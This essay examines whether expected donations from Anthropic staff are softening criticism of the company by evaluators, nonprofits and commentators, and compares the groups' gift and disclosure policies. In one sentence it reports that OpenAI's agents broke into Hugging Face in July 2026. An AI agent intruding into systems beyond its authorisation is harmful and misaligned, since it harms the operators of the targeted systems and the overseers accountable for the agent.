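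Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November, soon after the listing, to ask for the information missing from METR's report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, which she called highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

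Anthropic thus conceded the main objection to its redactions but did not change them. Byrne's committee has no connection with effective altruism, but it was following up on a fact METR had disclosed, and it can press Anthropic without depending on anyone there for grants or access to models. Anthropic's shares have traded for little more than two weeks, too short a time to tell whether the listing has led effective altruists to criticize the company less.

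### Do the harshest critics have least to lose?

| Critic | Main charge | Severity | Main funder | Exposure to Anthropic-linked money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The August risk report understated the acceleration of research | Moderate | Donors other than AI companies and their executives | Limited by its rules on gifts, but it needs Anthropic's permission for access |
| Throwaway account | Anthropic was dishonest about its ties to effective altruism | Moderate | Unknown | Unknown, though a donor could not identify the writer |
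| Oliver Habryka | Anthropic broke a promise when it rewrote the RSP | Severe | Donors to LessWrong | Considerable, since its supporters overlap with Anthropic's |
| Mowshowitz | Anthropic abandoned many of its commitments | Severe | Not established | Not established |
| Essayist on governance | Anthropic's leaders misled supporters, staff and the public | Very severe | Not established | Not established |
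| Essayist on the founders | They sped up a dangerous technology | Very severe | Not established | Probably low, as few of the company's staff would fund this view |

The table loosely fits the suspicion. The two most severe charges come from individual essayists, and the only evaluator is among the mildest critics. But people who think a company is doing something terrible would say so whether or not they hoped for donations from its staff, and the staff would be unlikely to donate to them. Their harshness may be the reason they have little to lose, rather than a result of it.

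METR's restraint has other explanations. An evaluator's job is to decide whether a particular claim is true, and "the public report understated this figure" is about as harsh as such a finding can get. METR also has reason to protect its access to Anthropic, which matters more to it than gifts it would refuse anyway. A better test compares METR with itself over time, as Bertrand and colleagues did with nonprofits that commented on regulations. Between May and November, the prospective Anthropic-linked donations became much larger and closer, but METR's criticism did not soften. In May it found the company's evidence inadequate, and in November it found that the company had told the public less than it knew.

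Habryka is the clearest exception to the suspected pattern. LessWrong depends on donations, and one of its larger donors has been Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round. Tallinn's donations may not come from his Anthropic shares, and there is no sign that he minds the criticism, but few people in the table have more obvious reasons than Habryka to stay on good terms with the company's investors and staff. He nonetheless publicly accused Anthropic of breaking its word, under a name well known in the field. His regret at having kept his doubts about FTX to himself may partly explain why.

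Apart perhaps from LessWrong, none of the critics in the table is an organisation known to be hoping for a large gift from Anthropic's staff. METR would refuse money from the company's executives, and the others wrote as individuals. The nonprofits preparing to expand with the new donations have the most to lose by criticising Anthropic, but the table contains almost nothing about them because it lists only those who spoke.

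## Signs of reluctance, and other explanations for silence

The best evidence that someone held back a criticism is their own account of doing so. An accusation by someone else is weaker evidence, because the accuser usually has to guess at motives. An inference from silence is weaker still, since people don't comment on most things. Almost everything effective altruists have said about reluctance to criticise Anthropic is an accusation or an inference from silence.

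### First-hand accounts

No named grantee or nonprofit employee is on record as withholding or softening criticism of Anthropic for fear of losing donations. The closest accounts concern other donors. Ozzie Gooen described his caution about Open Philanthropy, and Nathan Young described his caution about Sam Bankman-Fried.

This absence is weak evidence that nonprofits are speaking freely. A director who hopes for a grant in 2027 has good reason not to admit in 2026 that she cut a paragraph to get it. Young's account of his caution about Bankman-Fried came years after FTX collapsed. If nonprofits are censoring themselves now, the first admissions will probably come after the donors have decided whom to fund.

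Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, has described going quiet herself, but for a different reason. After the EA Forum's moderators reprimanded her for her anger at effective altruists, many of whom she considers part of the problem, she mostly stopped commenting there because she did not want to lose her account. She kept attacking Anthropic elsewhere.

### Charges against grantmakers

Elmore has also made the most specific charge that a funder protected Anthropic. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, posted around the end of 2025, she wrote that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause in AI development. She says she now knows that it did so "because they serve Anthropic's interests". In an earlier forum post, *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she wrote more vaguely that Open Philanthropy would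 not fund her group "for political reasons".

Elmore told the podcaster Liron Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, how she reached her conclusion. According to Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she had worked at Rethink Priorities, a research group whose main client was Open Philanthropy, so she knew how to approach the grantmaker. She first suggested a pause as a new cause area. Open Philanthropy often paid for quick studies of obscure causes, and she could not see why it would refuse to look at this one.

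Elmore later noticed that the grantmaker's AI safety programmes mostly trained technical researchers, many of whom then took jobs at AI companies. She pointed to Karnofsky's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, and said she had learned that people at the grantmaker privately called Anthropic "our player".

She knows first-hand that Open Philanthropy turned down her idea, but she inferred the reason, and she names no source for the "our player" remark. One of her supporting claims is also wrong. She told Shapira that Dustin Moskovitz gave $500 million or $700 million to start Anthropic, but the whole first funding round, which included other investors, raised $124 million. He did invest, so the error does not refute her, but it is a reason to be careful with the details that nobody can check.

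The timing matters more, because in 2023 the founders had not announced their pledge and Open Philanthropy was spending Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. If it did turn Elmore away for Anthropic's sake, it probably did so because of personal ties and Moskovitz's investment, not in the hope of donations from Anthropic's staff. A similar refusal today would be harder to interpret. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, called Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to become one of the two main vehicles for the new AI fortunes. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him that Coefficient did not have the same "personal stakes" as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

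Coefficient does not seem to have answered Elmore's charge in public. Transformer's March 2026 article reporting the charge quoted a statement from Coefficient about working with donors other than Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A spokesperson had told Fortune (2025) that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks, but this was a reply to critics on the other side, including the White House adviser David Sacks, who thought it was spreading too much fear of AI.

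A general statement from November 2024 comes closer to an answer. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, wrote on the EA Forum that most guesses he had heard about why the organisation declined a grant were wrong (lukeprog 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*). He said it was so uncertain about AI's risks and how to reduce them that most of its money in the field went to training people and basic research, not to advocacy for particular measures. That policy would exclude most pause campaigns, whatever anyone there thought of Anthropic. But it cannot be the full explanation, because Muehlhauser also said that groups Open Philanthropy supported regularly argued for rules that nearly all the leading AI companies opposed.

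In the same statement he called the companies' safety precautions inadequate and said that grantees and their senior staff criticised the companies too rarely. He later posted a colleague's list of grantees and staff who had criticised them. The list mistakenly included journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected it after Oliver Habryka asked. Habryka guessed that criticising Moskovitz could hurt a group's chances of a grant, and that criticising Open Philanthropy could too, though much less. Neither of them mentioned a group that had lost a grant for criticising Anthropic.

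PauseAI US, which wants to stop Anthropic's main work, has found money from other sources. Elmore says its funders include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's earliest investors.

Grantmakers can also hold back money from campaigners for other reasons, and the same fund is an example. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation with Chen, Habryka said the fund had stopped making quick grants to any advocacy organisation while its main round was under way. He thought this had delayed $3 million to $10 million, and that about 25 groups had been expecting money. He blamed the fund's risk aversion, and did not suggest that anyone was protecting Anthropic.

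In that conversation, Habryka did accuse many effective altruists of overpraising the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy because they feared that Anthropic donors' money would otherwise never reach charity. He called this "kind of a con". He also expected many Anthropic employees to feel burned within a year or two, when they discovered that advisers had not shown them grants they might find weird.

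If Habryka is right, people are already softening their criticism to keep Anthropic-linked donations coming, but that criticism is of an adviser, not of Anthropic. He named nobody who had done this, and he was planning a funding platform that would compete with Longview for the same donors. Chen warned that the AI he used to edit the published transcript sometimes distorted what the speakers meant.

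### The pull of the money

Abraham Rowe, who posts as abrahamrowe, published his reflections on Anthropic's money on 10 May 2026, partly because he regretted leaving a similar post unpublished before FTX collapsed. He had received job offers that paid far more than he needed and had no clear benefit for the world. Every day he felt pressure to move to San Francisco, where, people told him, he could multiply his influence over the future by 10 to 1,000. He was leaving his job to start a charity with a narrow purpose, and he felt the community was constantly signalling that this was a mistake.

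This is good first-hand evidence that the money was influencing people six months before Anthropic's listing. However, Rowe was writing about careers, and he did not describe withholding any criticism of Anthropic. He also did not think the company was another FTX. He wrote that many of the people he had met there were thoughtful and generous, and that the new funding would probably do good.

Nick Laing, who lives in Uganda and works in global health, wrote the most popular reply. He said the most disturbing thing about the forum was that people disliked giving any weight to conflicts of interest, even when the person arguing had a huge amount to gain. Instead, he said, they told each other to argue about the substance. He later cited Karnofsky's defence of the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, which he found less convincing than Karnofsky's usual work, as a case where readers should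 allow for the author's interests.

Another commenter, dan.pandori, doubted that the forum was so resistant. He wrote that people there constantly argued that safety researchers had drifted into building more powerful AI, and he asked Laing for an example of someone raising a conflict of interest and getting this response. Laing did not give one in the thread. Laing's complaint received 94 points, which suggests that many readers shared it, but also that he could make it without being punished.

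The norm Laing disliked has a good purpose, because an argument can be right even if the person making it will profit. The norm becomes a problem when readers cannot check the argument. Anyone can assess Karnofsky's reasoning about a pause by a single company, but when a claim relies on unpublished data, almost nobody outside Anthropic can assess it, and readers have little evidence besides who is making it.

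Other replies were similarly divided. Mjreard thought that people mostly disagreed with Rowe about which work did the most good, and that he should debate particular projects. Eric Neyman, who had sometimes steered people towards political donations, wrote that he was scared too. JamesÖz said he had seen a growing number of people and organisations "functionally cosplaying" an interest in effective altruism to improve their chances of funding. He did not name them, but people who feign a belief to get funding might also hide their real views for the same reason.

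Marcus Abramovitch thought that AI safety work was increasingly done in private documents and Slack channels, with only occasional public posts. This complicates any attempt to count public criticisms, because a group that says nothing about Anthropic in public may be objecting forcefully in private, perhaps to people at the company.

### Other reasons for staying quiet

The simplest alternative explanation for silence is that people agree with Anthropic. Some effective altruists think safety researchers need to work with the most capable models, and some have become more optimistic as they learned how the models behave. One commenter on *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (Elmore, 2025) guessed that most effective altruists opposed a pause because they thought it would increase the overall risk. But he also guessed that most of them disapproved of AI companies racing each other and opposing regulation,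 so people can oppose a pause without approving of Anthropic.

People who sincerely agree with a company should object when it abandons the position they agreed with. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which provided a test of that sincerity. Someone who had praised the commitment for years and then said nothing might have changed their mind, but they should be able to explain why. People who had always thought it unworkable had no reason to complain.

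Other people may have serious complaints about Anthropic but think OpenAI or Meta would be worse. Ben West reported similar reasoning from people who regretted their work on making AI more capable. The most common explanation he had heard was that they knew they disagreed with their company's leaders but thought leaving would be even worse. A critic who fears helping Anthropic's rivals should still support strict rules that bind every company, including rules Anthropic opposes, whereas a critic who fears Anthropic-linked donors has a reason to avoid supporting rules Anthropic opposes.

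The need for access to models could also make evaluators cautious. Elmore told Shapira that safety researchers outside the companies depend completely on the companies for permission to examine their models. That dependence should make evaluators gentle towards any company that gives them access, whether or not its staff donate to nonprofits. It should barely affect lawyers, journalists or campaigners who only read public documents. If they also became less critical as the donations approached, the need for access would not explain it.

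Hopes of a job at Anthropic are harder to separate from hopes of a donation, because both come from the same company and have grown with its value. One reader of Elmore's post argued that people who want a well-paid job there have a reason to ignore PauseAI and stay quiet. Carlsmith publicly criticised the whole industry while moving from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, which shows that blunt criticism does not always prevent someone from working there, though he had already been hired when he published. The best test would be at an organisation that refuses gifts from Anthropic's staff. If its junior researchers are still reluctant to criticise the company under their own names, while colleagues who would never work there are not, hopes of a job are a better explanation than hopes of a donation.

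Friendship tends to discourage criticism of individuals more than criticism of policies. Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community", as Transformer reported. A critic with friends at the company might attack its safety policy but avoid saying that a particular employee misled people. Friendship should also influence critics more in Berkeley than in Uganda, while Anthropic-linked donors may give in both places. Studying a malaria charity whose staff know nobody at the company would therefore be a good way to isolate the effect of money, but such a charity rarely has reason to comment on AI companies.

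Some criticism also does badly because of its tone. One commenter looked at the votes on Elmore's posts and found that many had done well, but that a post telling readers they were deluded scored only 3 from 60 votes. He recalled that the forum usually penalised sharp posts, whatever their merits. If tone is the reason, equally harsh posts about OpenAI should do badly too.

These causes can reinforce one another. An evaluator may like Anthropic's staff, need its models and hope for its donors' money at the same time. Elmore thinks opposition to a pause is strongest among effective altruists who work on AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. They are also the people most exposed to all three influences.

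### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI

A researcher could test for an effect of money by comparing how a nonprofit responds to similar actions by Anthropic and OpenAI, before and after it learned of the pledges. She would pair comparable events, such as weakening a safety policy or releasing a model without a promised report. She would remove the companies' names from the nonprofit's statements and have other people score how critical each statement was.

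Suppose a nonprofit criticised OpenAI over 8 of 10 events before the pledges and Anthropic over 7 of 10. Afterwards it still criticises OpenAI over 8 of 10, but Anthropic over only 4. The gap has grown by 30 percentage points, from 10 to 40. A researcher could compare this with the change at similar groups that refuse Anthropic-linked money. If their gap has grown by 20 points, most of the nonprofit's change probably has some other cause, such as genuine admiration for Anthropic, and only the remaining 10 points might come from donations. With ten events, 10 points represents criticism over a single event, so the researcher would need data on many groups and events.

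It is also hard to choose a date for a before-and-after comparison. Dario Amodei announced the founders' pledge in January 2026, but effective altruists were already estimating the size of staff donations in early 2025. Comparing 2024 with 2026 and leaving out 2025 would give a clearer result.

Finding similar conduct to compare is the hardest part. Elmore complained to Shapira that people were furious about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements but hardly talk about Anthropic's. That is the right kind of comparison, but a researcher would have to check whether the terms were equally harsh and whether the same people knew about both. Other events have no counterpart. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a group that criticised OpenAI more than Anthropic that month was not necessarily biased.

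OpenAI is also an imperfect comparison because it has its own large foundation. Berger told Smith that the OpenAI Foundation's interests overlap considerably with Coefficient's, including in preparing society for AI. Nonprofits may therefore be softening their criticism of both companies, which would leave the gap between the two unchanged. Including a company from which they expect no funding would help to show whether this is happening.

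Public statements don't show what an editor deleted, but an anonymous survey could if people trusted it. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see four harmless statements and the other half see the same four plus "I have softened a criticism of Anthropic because of possible donations". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20% of the second group have probably softened a criticism for this reason, and nobody has had to admit it individually. A precise estimate needs a large sample, and the relevant nonprofits may not have enough people.

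### Three predictions for 2031

The March 2026 essayist who warned that Anthropic's donors could capture the groups overseeing the company made three predictions for the following five years. The essayist described them as directional hypotheses rather than clean tests and admitted having no baseline figures.

| Prediction | Threshold | Available baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Anthropic shares dominates AI safety funding | More than 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits | No published total for the field |
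| Groups that recommend binding limits on AI development fall behind | Funding grows more slowly than the field's average | PauseAI US projected a budget of $440,000 and wanted to raise $1 million in 2026 |
| METR falls behind evaluators more aligned with Anthropic | Its budget grows more slowly, unless it gets substantial government or other non-industry money | No agreed list of "aligned" evaluators |

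Coefficient Giving's figures are only a partial baseline for the field. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported that the organization directed more than $1 billion in 2025, and that the part from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled. These totals include funding for global health and animal welfare.

Anthropic-linked donors could pass the 40% threshold by giving a small fraction of the money pledged. If all other donors gave AI safety groups $600 million a year, they would need to give a little over $400 million, about 0.6% of the $70 billion in employee pledges and matching shares. Passing the threshold would show that the field depended on these donors, but not that anyone had stopped criticising Anthropic.

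The prediction about groups that want binding limits addresses the worry more directly, but its result could mislead in either direction. If PauseAI US raised its $1 million and spent all of it, it would grow by 127%, probably much faster than the field, but it would still be tiny. If such groups grew more slowly than the field, donors might honestly have disagreed with them. A group that dropped its call for binding limits to attract donations might grow quickly and no longer count as a critic.

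METR's budget is a poor measure of punishment because METR turns down some of the money. The essayist accepted that METR might thrive or struggle for unrelated reasons, and gave more weight to a pattern across all three predictions than to any one of them.

The essayist also said the theory would be proved wrong if, by 2031, more than half of AI safety funding came from outside the industry and the groups' findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic. The funding condition can hold even if the first prediction comes true, for example if 45% of the money comes from Anthropic shares and 55% from governments and unrelated foundations. Anyone who wants to settle the question in 2031 should also decide now whether donations from Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, count as industry money.

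## What organisations disclose and which gifts they refuse

Nonprofits usually handle conflicts of interest with general rules because it is so hard to prove that money changed anyone's mind. They can refuse gifts from people they might have to criticise, or accept the gifts and disclose them. The groups that watch Anthropic have made very different choices, and several had published no rule on gifts from AI companies' employees when Transformer looked in March 2026.

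### Evaluators, researchers and journalists

METR seems to have tightened its rule. In an undated fundraising appeal on the EA Forum, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, but wanted such gifts to stay below half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that it was much stricter in practice. METR now tells donors that it cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". This rules out gifts from any Anthropic employee, including grants the employee recommends from a donor-advised fund.

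The ban costs METR donations that it could use to hire researchers. Barnes said in her appeal that METR competes with AI companies for researchers, that the companies' pay was soaring, and that fundraising to some degree limited whom METR could hire. Anthropic's staff understand METR's work better than most donors do, so METR is turning away some of the people most likely to support it.

METR's wording does not mention former employees or investors, so an engineer who resigned last month with $20 million of Anthropic stock could apparently still donate. METR's listed supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Both men invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Their support for METR may have nothing to do with their Anthropic shares. Still, under this rule METR would refuse $1,000 from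 a junior engineer but could accept a large grant from an early investor. METR names its main supporters without giving amounts, so readers cannot tell which of them it could operate without.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses corporate gifts from organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. It also "does not currently accept" personal gifts from their employees, a wording that means it could accept them after the lockups end. Tarbell also raised $28,650 through Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects (The Tarbell Center, 2025), but returned all of it in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, Sam Bankman-Fried's former colleague.

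Epoch AI accepts paid work from AI companies but publishes much more about its income. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts. Coefficient Giving's grants since 2022 total $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives a figure. Epoch dates almost half of that money to October 2026. It also names Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic among the organisations it has worked with, but does not list what each paid. The work listed for Anthropic is a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024. The page sets no limit on gifts from the companies' employees.

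FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, accepts no more than 10% of its annual revenue from for-profit AI developers or charities acting on their behalf, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. Under the same rule, a group with $10 million in annual revenue could take $1 million from Anthropic, presumably including any grant from the Public Benefit Fund. It could also take another $5 million from Anthropic's employees, because the rule doesn't limit their donations. FAR.AI promises to publish the share of its revenue that comes from consulting for for-profit AI developers. It says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, though confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models.

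Apollo Research, another evaluator, thinks companies should normally pay for evaluations. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes charging a fair market price, refusing any fee that depends on the result, and refusing other grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on its evaluation. An advantage of a fee over a donor's goodwill is that both sides know what it is for and when it ends. But an evaluator funded by fees still depends on getting more contracts.

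| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Personal gifts from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it, but uses free access to models | Refuses them, including gifts that employees direct |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses gifts from frontier developers | Refuses them "currently" |
| Apollo Research | Charges for evaluations and refuses other grants from companies it evaluates | No rule in its published norms |
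| FAR.AI | Accepts up to 10% of its revenue | No published policy in March 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Accepts payment for some work | No rule on its funding page |
| Center for AI Safety and MIRI | Not established | No published policy in March 2026 |

An organisation without a policy on Anthropic-linked gifts isn't necessarily accepting them. MIRI, which wants companies to stop building more powerful models, may never have had to decide whether to accept a large donation from an Anthropic engineer. But without a policy, neither donors nor readers can know what it would do, and its managers would have to decide after the money had been offered.

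### Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a rule about who may review the company's risk reports. The version that took effect in July requires an outside review when a report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and, in its public form, leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk.

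The reviewers must not have conflicts of interest. At a minimum, the reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not have a relative, romantic partner or housemate at the company. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026).

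The rules for selecting reviewers do not define a financial interest or mention donations. Karnofsky has acknowledged, though, that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to potential reviewers. Whether a gift from an employee counts as a financial interest depends on what has happened to it:

- **Cash that the nonprofit has already spent** gives it no stake in Anthropic's future. It may want another gift, but on an ordinary reading it has no financial interest.
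- **Anthropic shares that the nonprofit still holds** are plainly a financial interest, even if they came as a gift and carry almost no votes.
- **A firm promise of shares** is very similar, because the promise is worth less if the share price falls.
- **A gift that the nonprofit merely hopes for** gives it no legal claim on anything, so a lawyer would probably say that it has no financial interest.

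A nonprofit that only hopes for a gift of shares can still have a considerable interest in their price. Suppose an employee has promised a nonprofit 10,000 shares, worth $876,400 at the closing price on 23 November. If the price falls by 10%, the nonprofit loses $87,640. A second nonprofit has only heard that she is considering the same gift, and its director puts the chance at 50%. The same fall costs it $43,820 on average, so it has half as much reason to want the price not to fall.

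If the promise to the first nonprofit is binding, the employee must hand over the shares however critical the review is. If she is only considering a gift to the second, she can still decide against it. A hoped-for gift may therefore be a smaller financial interest than a promised one, but a stronger reason to please the donor.

Anthropic could exclude such a nonprofit under the policy's current text, which bars conflicts of interest in general and treats the ban on financial interests as a minimum. The policy also calls for reviewers whose incentives make them likely to be candid. But the example it gives is weak, because it describes teams that rely "entirely" on repeat work from Anthropic and its peers for their income and standing. A nonprofit that gets 40% of its budget from Anthropic's employees would not fit that description, since it depends on them only partly and the money does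 not come from the company.

A very strict reading would exclude many qualified reviewers. Anthropic wants people who have tested models for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. Few people have that experience, and many of them know Anthropic's staff. After the listing, reviewers may also come to own a little Anthropic stock through a pension or an index fund. Epoch invests part of its savings in AI and semiconductor stocks because it expects any gains to come when its work matters most. If those holdings ever include Anthropic, the policy as written would rule Epoch out as a reviewer.

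METR's ban on employees' gifts makes it one of the easier candidates to approve, but it has ties to Anthropic that no gift rule covers. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 on the basic idea of such policies, so METR is reviewing reports produced under a kind of policy it helped invent. It also needs Anthropic's cooperation. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication while the two were trying out the process. A formal reviewer under the RSP should be freer, because Anthropic says it will not restrict what reviewers publish, including criticism of its own conduct during the review, except to protect confidential information.

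### Karnofsky's ties to Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving has had to deal with its connections to Anthropic's founders since before Anthropic existed. In 2017, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it gave OpenAI $30 million. It publicly disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Few foundations publish such personal details about a grant. Readers could see the conflict of interest but not how much it had influenced the decision.

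Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. One reason was that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially because he was married to the president of a major AI company. A reader replied that the conflict of interest seemed more alarming if he was going to influence national policy. By his own account, Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on the RSP about a year after it adopted the policy in September 2023, and joined the company full-time in January 2025.

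He has left Coefficient and no longer takes part in its grant decisions, but many of its staff used to work for him. A programme officer considering a grant to one of Anthropic's critics may now be thinking about a former boss and his wife. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule, which covers officers who have relatives at the company or own its shares, would not apply.

Karnofsky left his wife's shares in Anthropic out of a forum post because he expected readers to assume that she owned significant equity in the company. He then edited the post to mention her shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, but declined to give the exact amount, which he did not think readers needed. He said he had not meant to suggest that the conflict of interest was unimportant or had no effect on his views.

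Regular readers of the forum probably knew about the marriage, but a legislator's assistant who followed a link to the post might not have. The amount is now easier to estimate because the seven founders' pledge implies that they owned about $20 billion each on average at the listing price.

### The stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have not disclosed which nonprofit received their Anthropic shares in 2025. Pollard reported the transfer, citing a statement their spokesperson gave the *New York Times*. The public also does not know how large the stake was, whether the nonprofit has kept it, or whether the couple have any say over the proceeds.

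The recipient of the shares matters most. If the shares went to a charity that the couple neither control nor advise, they have no more financial reason than any other bystander to want Anthropic to do well. If the shares went to a foundation or donor-advised fund that they advise, they can't get richer from them, but they have more money to direct to causes they care about whenever the price rises. Bass, the critic who accused METR of being on Anthropic's payroll, assumed that the shares had gone to the couple's own foundation, Good Ventures. The spokesperson's statement, as Pollard relayed it, neither confirms this nor rules it out.

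A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* accepted that the gift dealt with the couple's own conflict of interest, but pointed out that it might create one for whoever received the shares. If the recipient makes grants to AI safety groups, those groups may have a funder with a large holding in Anthropic without knowing it.

Tax filings might eventually settle the question. An American private foundation has to publish a return that shows its investments and names its large donors, but a public charity does not have to publish its donors' names. If the recipient is a private foundation that uses the calendar year, its return for 2025 was due in mid-November 2026 at the latest.

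### What a list of donors leaves out

Most nonprofits in the field are public charities, which must name their large donors in their returns to the US tax authority but can remove those names from the public copy. The donor lists on METR's and Epoch's websites are therefore largely voluntary. Returns are also filed long after the gifts they cover. If a charity that uses the calendar year received Anthropic shares in May 2027, the gift would first be counted in a return due in May 2028, or in November 2028 with the usual extension. By then the charity might have published several reports on Anthropic.

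When someone gives through a donor-advised fund, the charity that runs the account makes the grant, so the recipient may learn only the charity's name unless the donor chooses to be identified. Epoch's list names Tallinn, Carl Shulman and Likith Govindaiah as donors who gave through such funds, in amounts ranging from $100,000 to $600,000.

A charity that wants to refuse certain donors may struggle to recognise them. METR says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. On the same page, it recommends that most people donate through the website every.org, which it says passes the money on in batches. For small donations, the ban probably depends largely on donors reading the notice and obeying it.

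Regranting funds pool donors' money and let their own staff choose the recipients, which makes the original source even harder to identify. METR's supporters include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and the German group Effektiv Spenden. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* (2026) lists several regranting funds among Tarbell's funders, including the EA Infrastructure Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

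If an Anthropic employee put $1 million into a $10 million pooled fund, and the fund's staff then gave METR $500,000, her proportional share of the grant would be $50,000. METR's rule does not seem to forbid this, because she did not make or direct the grant. METR's list of supporters would name only the fund. There is no sign that this has happened, but it will become more likely as Anthropic's staff look for people to give their money away for them. If they join Coefficient's AI safety fund, grantees will presumably report a gift from Coefficient, as Epoch does now, and only Coefficient could then tell the public whose money it was.

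Epoch's list includes $200,000 credited to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who became an investor. Epoch says he "awarded" it through Manifund, where people can give out other donors' money as well as their own. Epoch does not specify whether this money was his own.

None of these lists includes money that an organisation only expects. American accounting rules require charities to record an unconditional promise to give, so a signed pledge of shares to a named nonprofit would appear in its accounts before the shares arrived. But Anthropic's employees have mostly pledged to charity in general, and a nonprofit cannot record a gift it merely hopes to receive. A group with no Anthropic-linked donors on its list could seek donations from ten Anthropic engineers in December 2026 and publish a mild report on the company in January, and its disclosure would still be complete.

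TNW described a related risk that would also not appear in any single group's accounts. As more of the money for independent scrutiny comes from shares in AI companies, a crash in those shares would cut the budget for auditing AI just when audits seemed most necessary. The funding does not yet depend on AI shares to that extent, because Coefficient's fortune comes mainly from Facebook. But nonprofits that replaced Coefficient's grants with gifts from Anthropic's staff would tie their income to the success of the company they watch, even if hundreds of people gave the money.

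### Telling readers at the right moment

Transformer's March 2026 article on Anthropic's donors is an example of useful disclosure. Near the start, the writer says that Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient and immediately discloses that it is Transformer's main funder. When the article quotes Jeff Kaufman's speculation about Anthropic's listing, it adds that Kaufman has donated to Tarbell. A footnote gives Tarbell's policy on gifts from AI companies and their employees, so readers can compare it with the policies of the groups in the article.

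The first version of Transformer's article still left out that Longview, which it named as a likely beneficiary of Anthropic's donors, had given money to Tarbell. Transformer added this on 12 March and corrected its account of METR's rules a day later. If a publication can forget one of its own conflicts of interest when writing about the subject, others will forget more, and a dated public correction is a reasonable remedy.

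The disclosures don't include amounts, and they cover only some kinds of ties. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars reporters from covering an AI company that employs their spouse. It also bars staff from owning shares in companies they cover, or in AI-related funds. But Transformer does not disclose friendships. This is understandable, since friends are much harder to list than shares, but friendship is one of the likelier reasons for gentle coverage in this field.

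OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and outside mathematicians wrote many of the questions. Epoch has admitted that it told only the contributors who explicitly asked about OpenAI's funding, so the others could not consider it when deciding whether to help. To avoid repeating this mistake, Epoch now plans to tell every contributor, whether or not they ask, and to name the funders whenever it releases a benchmark.

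AI companies also complain about funding. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that Tarbell, whose backers include Coefficient, had placed fellows at *Time*, Bloomberg and *The Verge*. According to *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025), OpenAI complained privately to NBC News that Tarbell had paid the author of a story about AI. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which funds Tarbell. A disclosure that named only Tarbell would not have told readers about the institute's money. Similarly, if a report on Anthropic named only a regranting fund, readers would not learn that Anthropic employees had given money through it.

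### Does disclosure make advice better?

One experiment suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess how much money was in a jar of coins. The guessers saw the jar briefly and from a distance, and each received a suggestion from an adviser who could examine it closely. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were also paid more if the guess was accurate, but others were paid more if it was high, and the experimenters told some of the guessers about this conflict.

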